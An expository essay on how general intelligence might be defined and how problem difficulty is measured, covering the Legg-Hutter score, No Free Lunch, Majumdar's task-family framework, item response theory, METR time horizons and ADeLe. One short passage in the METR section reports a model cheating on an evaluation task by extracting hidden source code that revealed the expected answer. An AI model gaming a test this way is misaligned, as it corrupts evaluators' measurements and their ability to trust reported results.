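Some environments have to weigh more than others, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The sequence doesn't rule out 58, but examiners mark it wrong because its rule is needlessly complicated. An agent that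 favours simple explanations will tend to do well under Legg and Hutter's weights.

The weights can also favour a narrow agent over a broad one. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. The narrow agent is perfect in the simplest and useless in the others, while the broad agent is mediocre in the simplest and perfect in the others.

| Complexity | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward |
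|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 bits | about 0.00098 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.25 | about 0.157 |

The narrow agent scores much higher. To overtake it, the broad agent would have to raise its reward in the simplest environment from 0.5 to about 0.87, because it has nothing left to gain in the other two. The example exaggerates the effect by having only one environment of each length. In the full sum, long programs far outnumber short ones, which partly offsets their lower weight. Still, even the rules of chess take thousands of bits in an ordinary programming language, so becoming perfect at chess alone would add almost nothing to an agent's score. An agent can therefore score highly without being able to do a wide range of things that people would find impressive.

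The formula also has no term for the time or memory an agent uses to choose its actions. Legg and Hutter left these out on purpose. When another researcher proposed testing machines only on problems that a computer can solve fairly quickly, they objected that such a practical restriction doesn't belong in the definition of intelligence. Because memory use doesn't affect the score, Leike and Hutter can prove that an agent gets as close as one likes to the highest possible score by following AIXI's first moves from a large enough table, whatever it does afterwards.

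### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its language, or more precisely on the universal machine that runs it, which theorists call the *reference machine*. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. This is harmless for many purposes, but in the Legg-Hutter score a difference of ten bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. If a different machine described the 10-bit environment above in 2 bits, and the 2-bit one in 10, the broad agent would score higher, by about 0.282 to 0.001.

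In an extreme example from Leike and Hutter, the agent's first action decides everything. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always zero. They alter an ordinary reference machine so that a program runs normally only if it begins with ten zeros, and every other program produces the heaven-or-hell environment. Since only about one in a thousand random programs begins with ten zeros, that one environment gets about 99.9% of the weight. An agent that picks the right first action scores above 0.999, and one that picks the wrong action scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. The altered machine is still universal, and it can imitate the ordinary one by adding only ten bits to each program.

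Using similar constructions, Leike and Hutter prove that any program that chooses actions, even one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI has the highest score only when the examiner uses the machine that AIXI was built on, and with a badly chosen machine it can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the score is entirely subjective.

Nobody has managed to say which machines are natural, so the obvious remedy of insisting on a natural machine isn't yet available. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines turning into one another at random, with a change more likely if it takes only a short program. He looked for the machines that would be most common in the long run, but found that no stable long-run pattern exists. Another option is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine,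 and be imitated by it, using short programs, but then someone has to choose the standard machine.

These perverse machines are contrived, and two researchers using ordinary programming languages would probably agree that a good learner beats a program that does nothing. But they might well disagree about which of two good learners is better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, accepts that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It suggests treating the choice as a soft way of favouring some environments over others, and using as much data as possible from interesting sources to decide which to favour. Choosing a machine therefore amounts to judging which problems matter, which a measure over all problems was supposed to avoid.

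### No Free Lunch

One could try to avoid that judgement by giving every problem the same weight. This is possible if the set of problems is finite, but then no solver is better overall than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a result of this kind, known as a No Free Lunch theorem, in 1997.

Wolpert and Macready's theorem is about searching a finite set of places, each of which holds one of a finite set of values. A search strategy looks in one place at a time, never in the same place twice, and may use what it has found to decide where to look next. They proved that if every possible way of assigning values to places is counted equally, any two strategies have the same chance of finding any given sequence of values in any given number of looks.

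Three closed boxes are each either empty or contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. One person opens the boxes from left to right. Another starts in the middle, then goes right if she found a coin and left if she didn't. After one look, each has found a coin in four of the eight arrangements. After two looks, each has found at least one in six, and after three looks in seven, since one arrangement has no coins. When the only coin is in the left-hand box, the first person finds it sooner, but the second person makes up for this in other arrangements.

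A similar theorem applies to learning. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states informally that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged equally over all possible target functions. For example, suppose a lamp has been on for nine evenings in a row. Of the 1,024 possible records of ten evenings, only two begin with nine evenings on. The lamp is on for the tenth evening in one of them and off in the other. If all records are equally likely, predicting "on" is no more likely to be right than predicting "off".

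Counting all the possibilities equally amounts to assuming that someone decided each evening by tossing a fair coin. Nobody could then learn anything from the past about the future. The theorem no longer applies once there is a pattern that some strategies can exploit. If whoever fills the boxes always puts coins in exactly two neighbouring boxes, the middle box always contains one. The person who starts there succeeds at once, while the person who starts on the left may need a second look.

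Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally, so No Free Lunch doesn't apply to their score, and agents can differ greatly on it. AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised algorithm may beat it on some sets of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the tests become broader, provided it has had the same training data.

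Goldfeder and colleagues use No Free Lunch to argue that any definition of AGI covering everything computable describes something impossible, because no single algorithm works best for every problem. No algorithm does, but Hassabis claimed only that brains could learn everything computable, not that they would be the best at it. In the example with the boxes, every strategy eventually finds a coin if there is one.

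They also argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a child who learns to add with pen and paper can do infinitely many sums without spending any energy on most of them. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can do harm (called negative transfer) when the tasks make conflicting demands. How much a system loses by being broad therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common, and No Free Lunch can't settle that because it assumes there are no patterns to share.

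### Counting what a brain can't represent

The claim that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems relies on a counting argument. Goldfeder and colleagues give the argument only in words, but LeCun had used the example of a million nerve fibres, roughly the number in one optic nerve, in his December exchange with Hassabis.

Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task means answering yes or no to each pattern of signals. With two fibres there are four patterns. A rule assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible rules. With ten fibres there are 1,024 patterns and 2^1,024 rules, which is more than 10³⁰⁰. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) rules.

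The number of possible brains is tiny by comparison. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections, and 32 bits are enough to describe each one, then 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe the whole brain. So there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains, and even if each followed a different rule, nearly all of the rules would be left over. Even with only 52 fibres, there are more rules than possible brains.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite machine, including any that LeCun and his colleagues hope to build. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰ bits in total, couldn't cover all the rules for 266 fibres. The argument does refute the claim that a finite brain could hold the answer to every possible task. Hassabis can accept this because he allows the brain extra memory, and with enough memory any one of these rules can in principle be computed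 by looking up the answer in a list.

It is also doubtful whether most of these rules are problems. Fewer than one in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the complete list of its answers. The rest have practically no pattern, so learning the answers for a billion images wouldn't help anyone predict the answer for the next one. Nobody could set such a problem, because the list of correct answers wouldn't fit in the universe and there would be no other way to mark the attempts. If a problem needs a stated test of success, almost none of the rules LeCun counts are problems. "Is there a cat in this picture?" is different, because pictures of cats have a lot in common. By counting every rule equally, LeCun makes the same assumption as No Free Lunch.

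A better version of the argument would count only rules with short descriptions. One such rule is whether the million signals, read as a binary number, are divisible by seven. A one-line program can check this. Nobody could see the answer by looking, but a person with paper could do the division in about twelve days, working at one digit a second without sleep. Nobody has worked out what share of such simple rules people can learn, or how long it would take them. Goldfeder and colleagues' examples of chess and echolocation are more useful evidence than the huge numbers, because people or animals actually perform these tasks, and humans do them badly.

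### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that human intelligence isn't general "in any meaningful way" and that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They think a useful definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and provide a way to measure progress, and they argue that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. They call the Legg-Hutter definition infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent because those abilities aren't general. They say OpenAI's definition provides no way to measure progress because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

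Their replacement is *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by speed of learning, so the system doesn't have to be good at everything at once, and they expect it to consist of specialised parts. They doubt that one AI model for both predicting protein shapes and folding laundry would beat specialised models at either task, unless it had specialised parts itself. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of what concentrating on one task can achieve. They note that many large AI models send each query to only some of their internal components, which they regard as a form of specialisation.

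This proposal still depends on which problems count. Goldfeder and colleagues include the word "utility" to exclude an endless supply of useless tasks, but they don't define it and say that their argument doesn't depend on how others define it. But this word rules out the patternless functions, which provide most of the evidence from counting that humans are narrow. Hassabis could exclude them too and still call humans general.

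Comparing how fast systems learn also requires a list of tasks. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and Finnish in a year, and another learns Finnish in an hour and chess in a year. Neither is the faster learner until somebody decides how much each skill matters. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures how efficiently a system acquires skills but specifies a range of tasks.

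Many AI researchers never thought that general intelligence had to be unlimited. Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" by using it as the title of a 2005 book. His *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) reports broad agreement that no real system, including humans, has unlimited generality given realistic limits on time and memory. Every real system will be unacceptably slow at learning some things. *Generative AI vs. AGI*, like *If Anyone Builds It*, treats generality as a matter of degree, but Goertzel thinks it can be measured. Humans are nowhere near the top of such a scale, but they are presumably above rats and worms.

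People often describe things as general in a limited sense, though Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction. A general hospital can't cure every disease, but it is still more general than an eye clinic. Treating generality as a matter of degree is a good answer to the claim that humans aren't general in any meaningful way, because it lets us say how humans differ from rats, but it doesn't give us a scale for measuring generality.

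Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no solver does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so this comparison can't rank solvers without weighting the environments. For any solver, there is an environment that rewards exactly what that solver does and punishes everything else. For instance, one environment gives rewards forever if the first move is the one a particular rat would make, and never otherwise. If a human would move differently, the rat does better there. So even the claim that humans are more general than rats requires giving such environments little weight or leaving them out.

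### Narrower sets of problems

Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". The limit could be hard, excluding all other tasks, or soft, giving them less weight. They warn that a hard limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make AIXI a useful ideal. A soft limit keeps every task in the sum, but someone must still choose the weights.

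Tasks of human interest include more than the tasks humans can do. Predicting next month's weather interests almost everyone, though nobody can do it reliably. Defining the set by interest therefore avoids Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint that human-centred definitions leave out useful tasks beyond human ability. The word "future" is harder to apply. Deutsch's example of uranium is relevant here, because a list of interesting problems drawn up in 1900 would have left out nuclear physics. Revising the list as people learn will make it more complete, but scores from different years may no longer be comparable.

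Majumdar argues that a choice of this kind is unavoidable. A definition that covers every task, including the halting problem, asks for the impossible. If the definition covers a restricted set that a system can master, then the restriction does most of the work. He therefore says that a claim that something is an AGI has no definite meaning unless it specifies four things:

- A *task family*, the set of tasks that count.
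- A *distribution*, which gives the probability that each task will come up.
- A *performance measure*, which says how well the system did on a task.
- A *budget* of computing, memory, practice, time and help from outside tools.

Suppose a translation program gets 95% of French sentences right and 20% of Finnish ones. Its average is 87.5% if nine in ten requests are for French, but 27.5% if nine in ten are for Finnish. The program is the same in both cases, so the question of how good it is at translation in general has no answer until someone states the mix of requests. Majumdar's four items also help show what the other definitions leave open.

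| Proposal | Task family | Distribution or weights | Performance measure | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter score | All computable environments | Simpler ones weigh more, on a chosen machine | Expected total reward | No limit on computing |
| No Free Lunch | All ways of assigning values to places | Equal | Values found | A fixed number of looks |
| Hassabis's reply | Anything computable | Not stated | Whether the system could learn it | Enough time, memory and data |
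| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Tasks humans can do, and other useful ones | Not stated | Speed of learning | Realistic, but with no figures |

Hassabis might say that he doesn't need a distribution over tasks, because he is claiming that a brain could learn every computable task. That reply is valid, since a claim about every member of a set doesn't depend on how common each member is. But it works only because he also doesn't fix the time and resources available. If they are fixed, some tasks will be out of reach, and it matters how often those tasks come up.

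Majumdar proves several theorems about his definition, some of which are less significant than they sound. To show that generality is relative, he takes a system that does well on one task and badly on another, and compares a distribution containing only the first task with one containing only the second. That is enough for a proof, but we can infer little from it about realistic mixtures of tasks. He also proves that if someone may choose any distribution, a system's guaranteed average is no better than its result on its worst task.

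Majumdar's claim about fragility goes further than his proof. He says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, provided there is at least one task it fails. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they come up. Majumdar's proof moves some of the weight onto a task the system fails. Moving 6% disqualifies the system, whatever its record was before. But if the system had been succeeding all the time, moving 1% would leave it at 99%, and it would still qualify. Only a system that barely qualified is vulnerable to very small changes.

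## How problems are ordered by difficulty

Once someone has specified Majumdar's four items, a system has a definite average score, but we can't tell from the average how hard the problems it solved were. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, averaged 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that this figure is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular AIME question, even if we know that the question is very easy or very hard. To predict that, we need a scale of *difficulty*, which numbers or ranks problems by how demanding they are. Without such a scale, it also makes no sense to say that a system can solve any problem up to some limit. Researchers have built scales from different kinds of information, and these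 scales often rank the same problems differently.

### How long a blind search would take

Levin search, which tries every program at once, suggests one scale of difficulty. It takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps to find an *l*-bit program that runs for *t* steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is *l* + log₂ *t*. Levin's *Kt* is the lowest value of this sum for any program that gives the right answer, so each extra unit of *Kt* doubles the search time.

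For example, suppose two programs print the same answer. One is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps, so it scores 20 + 10 = 30. The other is 25 bits long but runs for only 16 (2⁴) steps, so it scores 25 + 4 = 29. If no program scores lower, the answer has a Kt of 29. The 20-bit program would score better on Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't include running time. Levin search would reach the 25-bit program first, after about 540 million steps, compared with 1.1 billion for the 20-bit program.

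Including the running time also makes Kt computable. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because a short program that is still running might yet print the answer. But with Kt, once we have a program that scores 29, a 10-bit program can beat it only by finishing in fewer than 2¹⁹ steps, so we can stop running it after that many.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) gives this as the reason the C-test uses Kt. José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado introduced the test in 1998. It consists of letter series to continue, like those in IQ tests. Programs in a very small programming language generate the series, so the examiner can work out the difficulty of each one before anybody takes the test. A series with a difficulty of 9 begins a, d, g, j and skips two letters each time, so the answer is m. A series with a difficulty of 12 begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates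 between a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and a, c, e, which skips one letter each time, so the answer is g.

Every finite series has many possible continuations. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8 could be followed by 58. The C-test therefore admits a series only if all the programs of nearly minimal length that produce it also produce the same next letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this requirement. The rule "the *n*th letter *n* times" predicts another c, while "one a, then every letter twice" predicts d, and the two rules are about equally simple. More letters would show which rule is right.

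The test has the same number of series at each difficulty, and the examiner can weight all difficulties equally or give the harder ones more weight. The Legg-Hutter score instead gives simple environments the most weight. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues that Legg and Hutter are wrong to measure the complexity of the environment rather than that of the solution. In a letter series, the program that generates the letters is also the solution, but in other tasks the two can be very different. A video game with a million lines of code might give full marks to a player who holds down one key. He therefore bases difficulty on the simplest policy that does well enough at the task, although someone has to choose the score that counts as well enough.

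People solved fewer of the letter series as Kt rose, but on other problems Kt can differ greatly from what a person would call difficulty. It measures how hard a solution is to find for a searcher who knows nothing, and running time adds very little to it. Chess, for example, has around 10⁴⁵ possible positions. Looking at each of them once would add only about 150 bits to a program's score, the same as 19 extra characters of text, but a solver given that program would never finish running it.

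Kt also depends on the reference machine, as *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* acknowledges. Continuing "William I, William II, Henry I" is easy for anyone who has learned the kings and queens of England, but a machine with no knowledge of history needs a long program that spells out the names. To address this, Hernández-Orallo's 2026 paper uses a language model as the reference machine, so that a program is a prompt in ordinary words. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" continues the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. A prompt counts as more bits if the model gives its wording a lower probability, given the visible part of the series. In place of running time, the paper uses the logarithm of the number of word fragments that the model processes while answering.

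Hernández-Orallo gave the resulting test to twelve language models and found a rank correlation of −0.79 between an item's Kt and how well they did on it. This is good evidence that the scale predicts how difficult items are for such models. The scale still depends on the reference machine, because a model trained on different books would give different values. But this choice of machine is less arbitrary, because the model has roughly the knowledge of an educated person.

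The examiner can also rate items that no test-taker has solved, because he starts from the answer and builds the question. This doesn't work when nobody knows the answer. We could put an upper bound on the Kt of the answer to a letter series by examining it, but we can't get even an upper bound this way for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because we have no cure to examine.

### How the work grows

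Computer scientists more often rank problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. They count the steps that the best possible program takes on the hardest input of each length. A *complexity class* is a set of problem families for which this growth stays within the same limit. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. One such question is whether a road map contains a route shorter than 100 kilometres between two towns. The larger class EXPTIME allows the number of steps to grow exponentially. Chess, generalized to boards of any size, is in EXPTIME but not in P.

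These classes depend much less on the machine than Kt does. Ordinary computers can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a problem in P on one of them is in P on all of them. A problem's class also doesn't depend on who, if anyone, has solved it.

Complexity classes rank only families of problems, so a single problem, such as who wins from one position on an ordinary chessboard, has no place in the ranking. A method whose number of steps grows faster can still be quicker, even for moderately large inputs. If one method takes *n*¹⁰ steps and another takes 2ⁿ, the exponential method is about 87 times faster at *n* = 50 and stays faster until *n* reaches 59.

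Problems in the same family, and therefore the same complexity class, can also differ enormously in difficulty. In a satisfiability problem, the solver must choose "true" or "false" for each of many variables to meet a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. But in the early 1990s, researchers who generated such problems at random found that most were easy. If there are few conditions per variable, nearly any sensible choice works, and if there are many, contradictions show up quickly. The hardest had about 4.3 conditions per variable.

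Worst-case rankings can therefore make practical problems look harder than they are. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns belongs to a family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method, yet in 2006 a team of mathematicians completed a proof that they had found the shortest tour of 85,900 points. These rankings don't apply to many everyday problems, such as comforting a grieving friend, which don't come as a series of ever longer inputs with a right answer for each.

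### Who succeeds

Examiners have a method that requires no theory of why a question is hard. They give the same questions to many people and infer the difficulties from the results. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1950s and 1960s, does this with a formula for the chance that a person answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the person's ability.
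- b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a is the slope, which says how sharply the question separates stronger people from weaker ones.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and someone one unit below has a 27% chance. The examiner doesn't know any of these numbers at first. A computer adjusts them together until the predicted chances fit the record of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. A question that only strong candidates answer correctly gets a high difficulty, and candidates who answer such questions correctly get a high ability.

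*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same formula to AI. Ho and Denain work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The paper treats a whole benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as one question, and uses a model's percentage score in place of the chance of success. If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

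This puts models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. If one model took tests A and B, and another took B and C, their scores on B link all three tests. The zero and the size of the units are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which noun a sentence refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Epoch publishes a continually updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

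The scale provides very little information about a problem that everybody fails. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because almost all the models scored near zero on them. Hernández-Orallo objects more generally that such methods can't predict how difficult a question is until somebody has solved it. Nobody could use such a method to measure how far a new problem lies beyond the abilities of the best human or machine.

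The results also depend on who takes the test. A question in Finnish looks hard if most of the candidates are Spanish and easy if most of them are Finns. One difficulty figure is enough only when the same questions are hard for everyone. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture everything about an AI model. They found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that includes images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted with images. Still, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores, which is a lot for a formula that assumes a single ability.

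### How long a skilled person takes

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its *50% time horizon*, the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of them requires writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any payment twice. According to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*, experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to complete it.

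METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

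Each AI system makes six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The horizon formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) corresponds to this curve:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system has a 67% chance at a one-hour task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, except that METR measures the difficulty before any machine attempts the task. The horizon is measured in human time, not the machine's working time, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

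*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's horizon estimates for successive models, which rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the point where success falls to half, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the collection.

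In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

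*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, is METR's next update, published in November 2026. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can extend the scale upwards, but they are expensive to time, because several experts might have to be paid to spend half a year on a task instead of an afternoon.

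The human time for a task depends on whom METR times. METR warns that its figures describe someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and that a person who already knows the code would be faster. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people is very small and biased. Both problems affect the comparison with people more than they affect the order of the tasks, since a newcomer and an insider may well agree about which task is longer.

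Marcus objects to the premise that expert time measures difficulty at all. He mocks forecasts based on METR's chart by pointing to a task that takes a person seconds, circling the r's in "strawberry". METR's results partly support him. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If expert time had captured everything that made these tasks hard for GPT-5, the model would have had a similar chance of success on all of them.

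*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined more closely how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. It estimated this relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

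Outside METR's collection, human time still predicts success on average. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, OpenAI's AI agents were completing 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs to 25% on tasks that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI doesn't say that these tasks were equally long, so length may explain some of the gap.

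In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam combines OpenAI's figures with similar ones from Google and calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on real research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times higher. Although these estimates are extrapolated from other test scores rather than measured, a gap this large suggests that two tasks can take a person the same time and still differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas real research tasks are often vague.

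### Separate demands

Zhou and colleagues rate several demands of each question separately instead of choosing a single measure of difficulty. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much of it there is. A written guide to each scale describes the levels from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applies the guides to each question, and Zhou and colleagues checked that its ratings agreed with human ratings.

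For example, in one logic puzzle, the solver reads four statements about how five groups, A to E, overlap, and must work out what follows about A and E. This puzzle might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds. In another problem, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. This problem might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

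Measuring difficulty by human time mixes a task's length with the reasoning it requires. Ten easy additions are no harder to understand than one, but a student who gets each right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. To avoid this problem, METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent parts, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks. ADeLe can include such tasks because it rates their volume on a separate scale from the reasoning they require.

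Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales. They gave the questions to 15 language models and used the results to estimate each model's abilities on the same scales. In their simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 attempts a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict it will fail because its second ability is 2 and the question's second demand is 4. Comparing averages would be misleading, since the model's average ability is well above the question's average demand.

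The researchers got better predictions by training a separate program to estimate each model's chance of success from the 18 ratings. This program was more accurate than two types of predictor that worked from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that weren't in its training data. These results suggest that the ratings capture something real about what makes questions hard for language models. They don't show that the 18 scales are the right ones for other kinds of solver, since the researchers chose them partly because they apply to language models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in *Nature* under the same title.

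### Multiplication, faces and Moravec's paradox

The scales differ most obviously on tasks that people and computers do differently, such as multiplying two 100-digit numbers or recognising a friend's face.

| Scale | Multiplying 100-digit numbers | Recognising a friend's face |
|---|---|---|
| Kt | Low, with a short program and about 10,000 steps | Unknown, but the programs that work run to millions of bits |
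| Complexity class | Work grows no faster than the square of the length | None, without a precisely defined family of problems |
| Who succeeds, among people without paper | Almost nobody, so the difficulty is very high but uncertain | Almost everybody, so the difficulty is very low |
| Time for a skilled person with paper | About three hours | Under a second |
| Separate demands | Modest reasoning, high volume | Mainly vision, for which ADeLe has no scale |

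The multiplication takes a person more than 10,000 times as long as recognising the face, but the programs we have for recognising faces are much longer than those for multiplication. Much shorter face-recognition programs may exist, but nobody has found one. The two scales therefore rank the problems in opposite orders, and both orders are valid because each scale measures something real.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is the paradox that LeCun brought up. Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' senses and movement improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. We think recognising a face is simple because we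 don't notice how much work our brains do, whereas we notice every step of a long multiplication because we have to do it slowly and deliberately.

Moravec's order has changed since then. In 2018, Jonathon Phillips and colleagues reported that the best face-matching program they tested did about as well as professional forensic face examiners. Machines had gone from being unable to recognize faces to doing it very well, although the task was the same. A ranking based on what machines can currently do therefore partly reflects what engineers have worked on, and it soon goes out of date. It may also differ from the human ranking within a single subject. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues noted that language models could solve very challenging college mathematics and yet struggle with some basic arithmetic.

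### What a partial order rules out

If we keep separate ratings instead of combining them, problems have only a *partial order*. One problem is at least as hard as another if it demands at least as much on every scale. Two problems are incomparable if each demands more than the other on some scale. The puzzle about A and E needs more logic than the puzzle about Sally's marble but less understanding of people, so the two are incomparable.

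Problems can always be put in a single order, for example by adding up each problem's ratings, but there may be no order in which every solver succeeds up to some point and fails beyond it. A pocket calculator can multiply large numbers but can't recognise a face, while a toddler can recognise her mother but can't multiply. Whichever of these problems is ranked as harder, one of the two solvers will solve it and fail the easier one.

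A single order of difficulty fits all solvers only if, of any two, one can solve every problem the other can. Ranking the problems by how many solvers fail them then gives that order. If two solvers can each solve a problem that the other can't, no single order fits both, even with more data or better statistics.

A single order works fairly well for language models, as the results from Ho and colleagues show, because the models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text. It works less well when the tasks are more varied. In METR's November update, the models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but when they had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A single order is even less plausible when the solvers also include people, calculators and cats.

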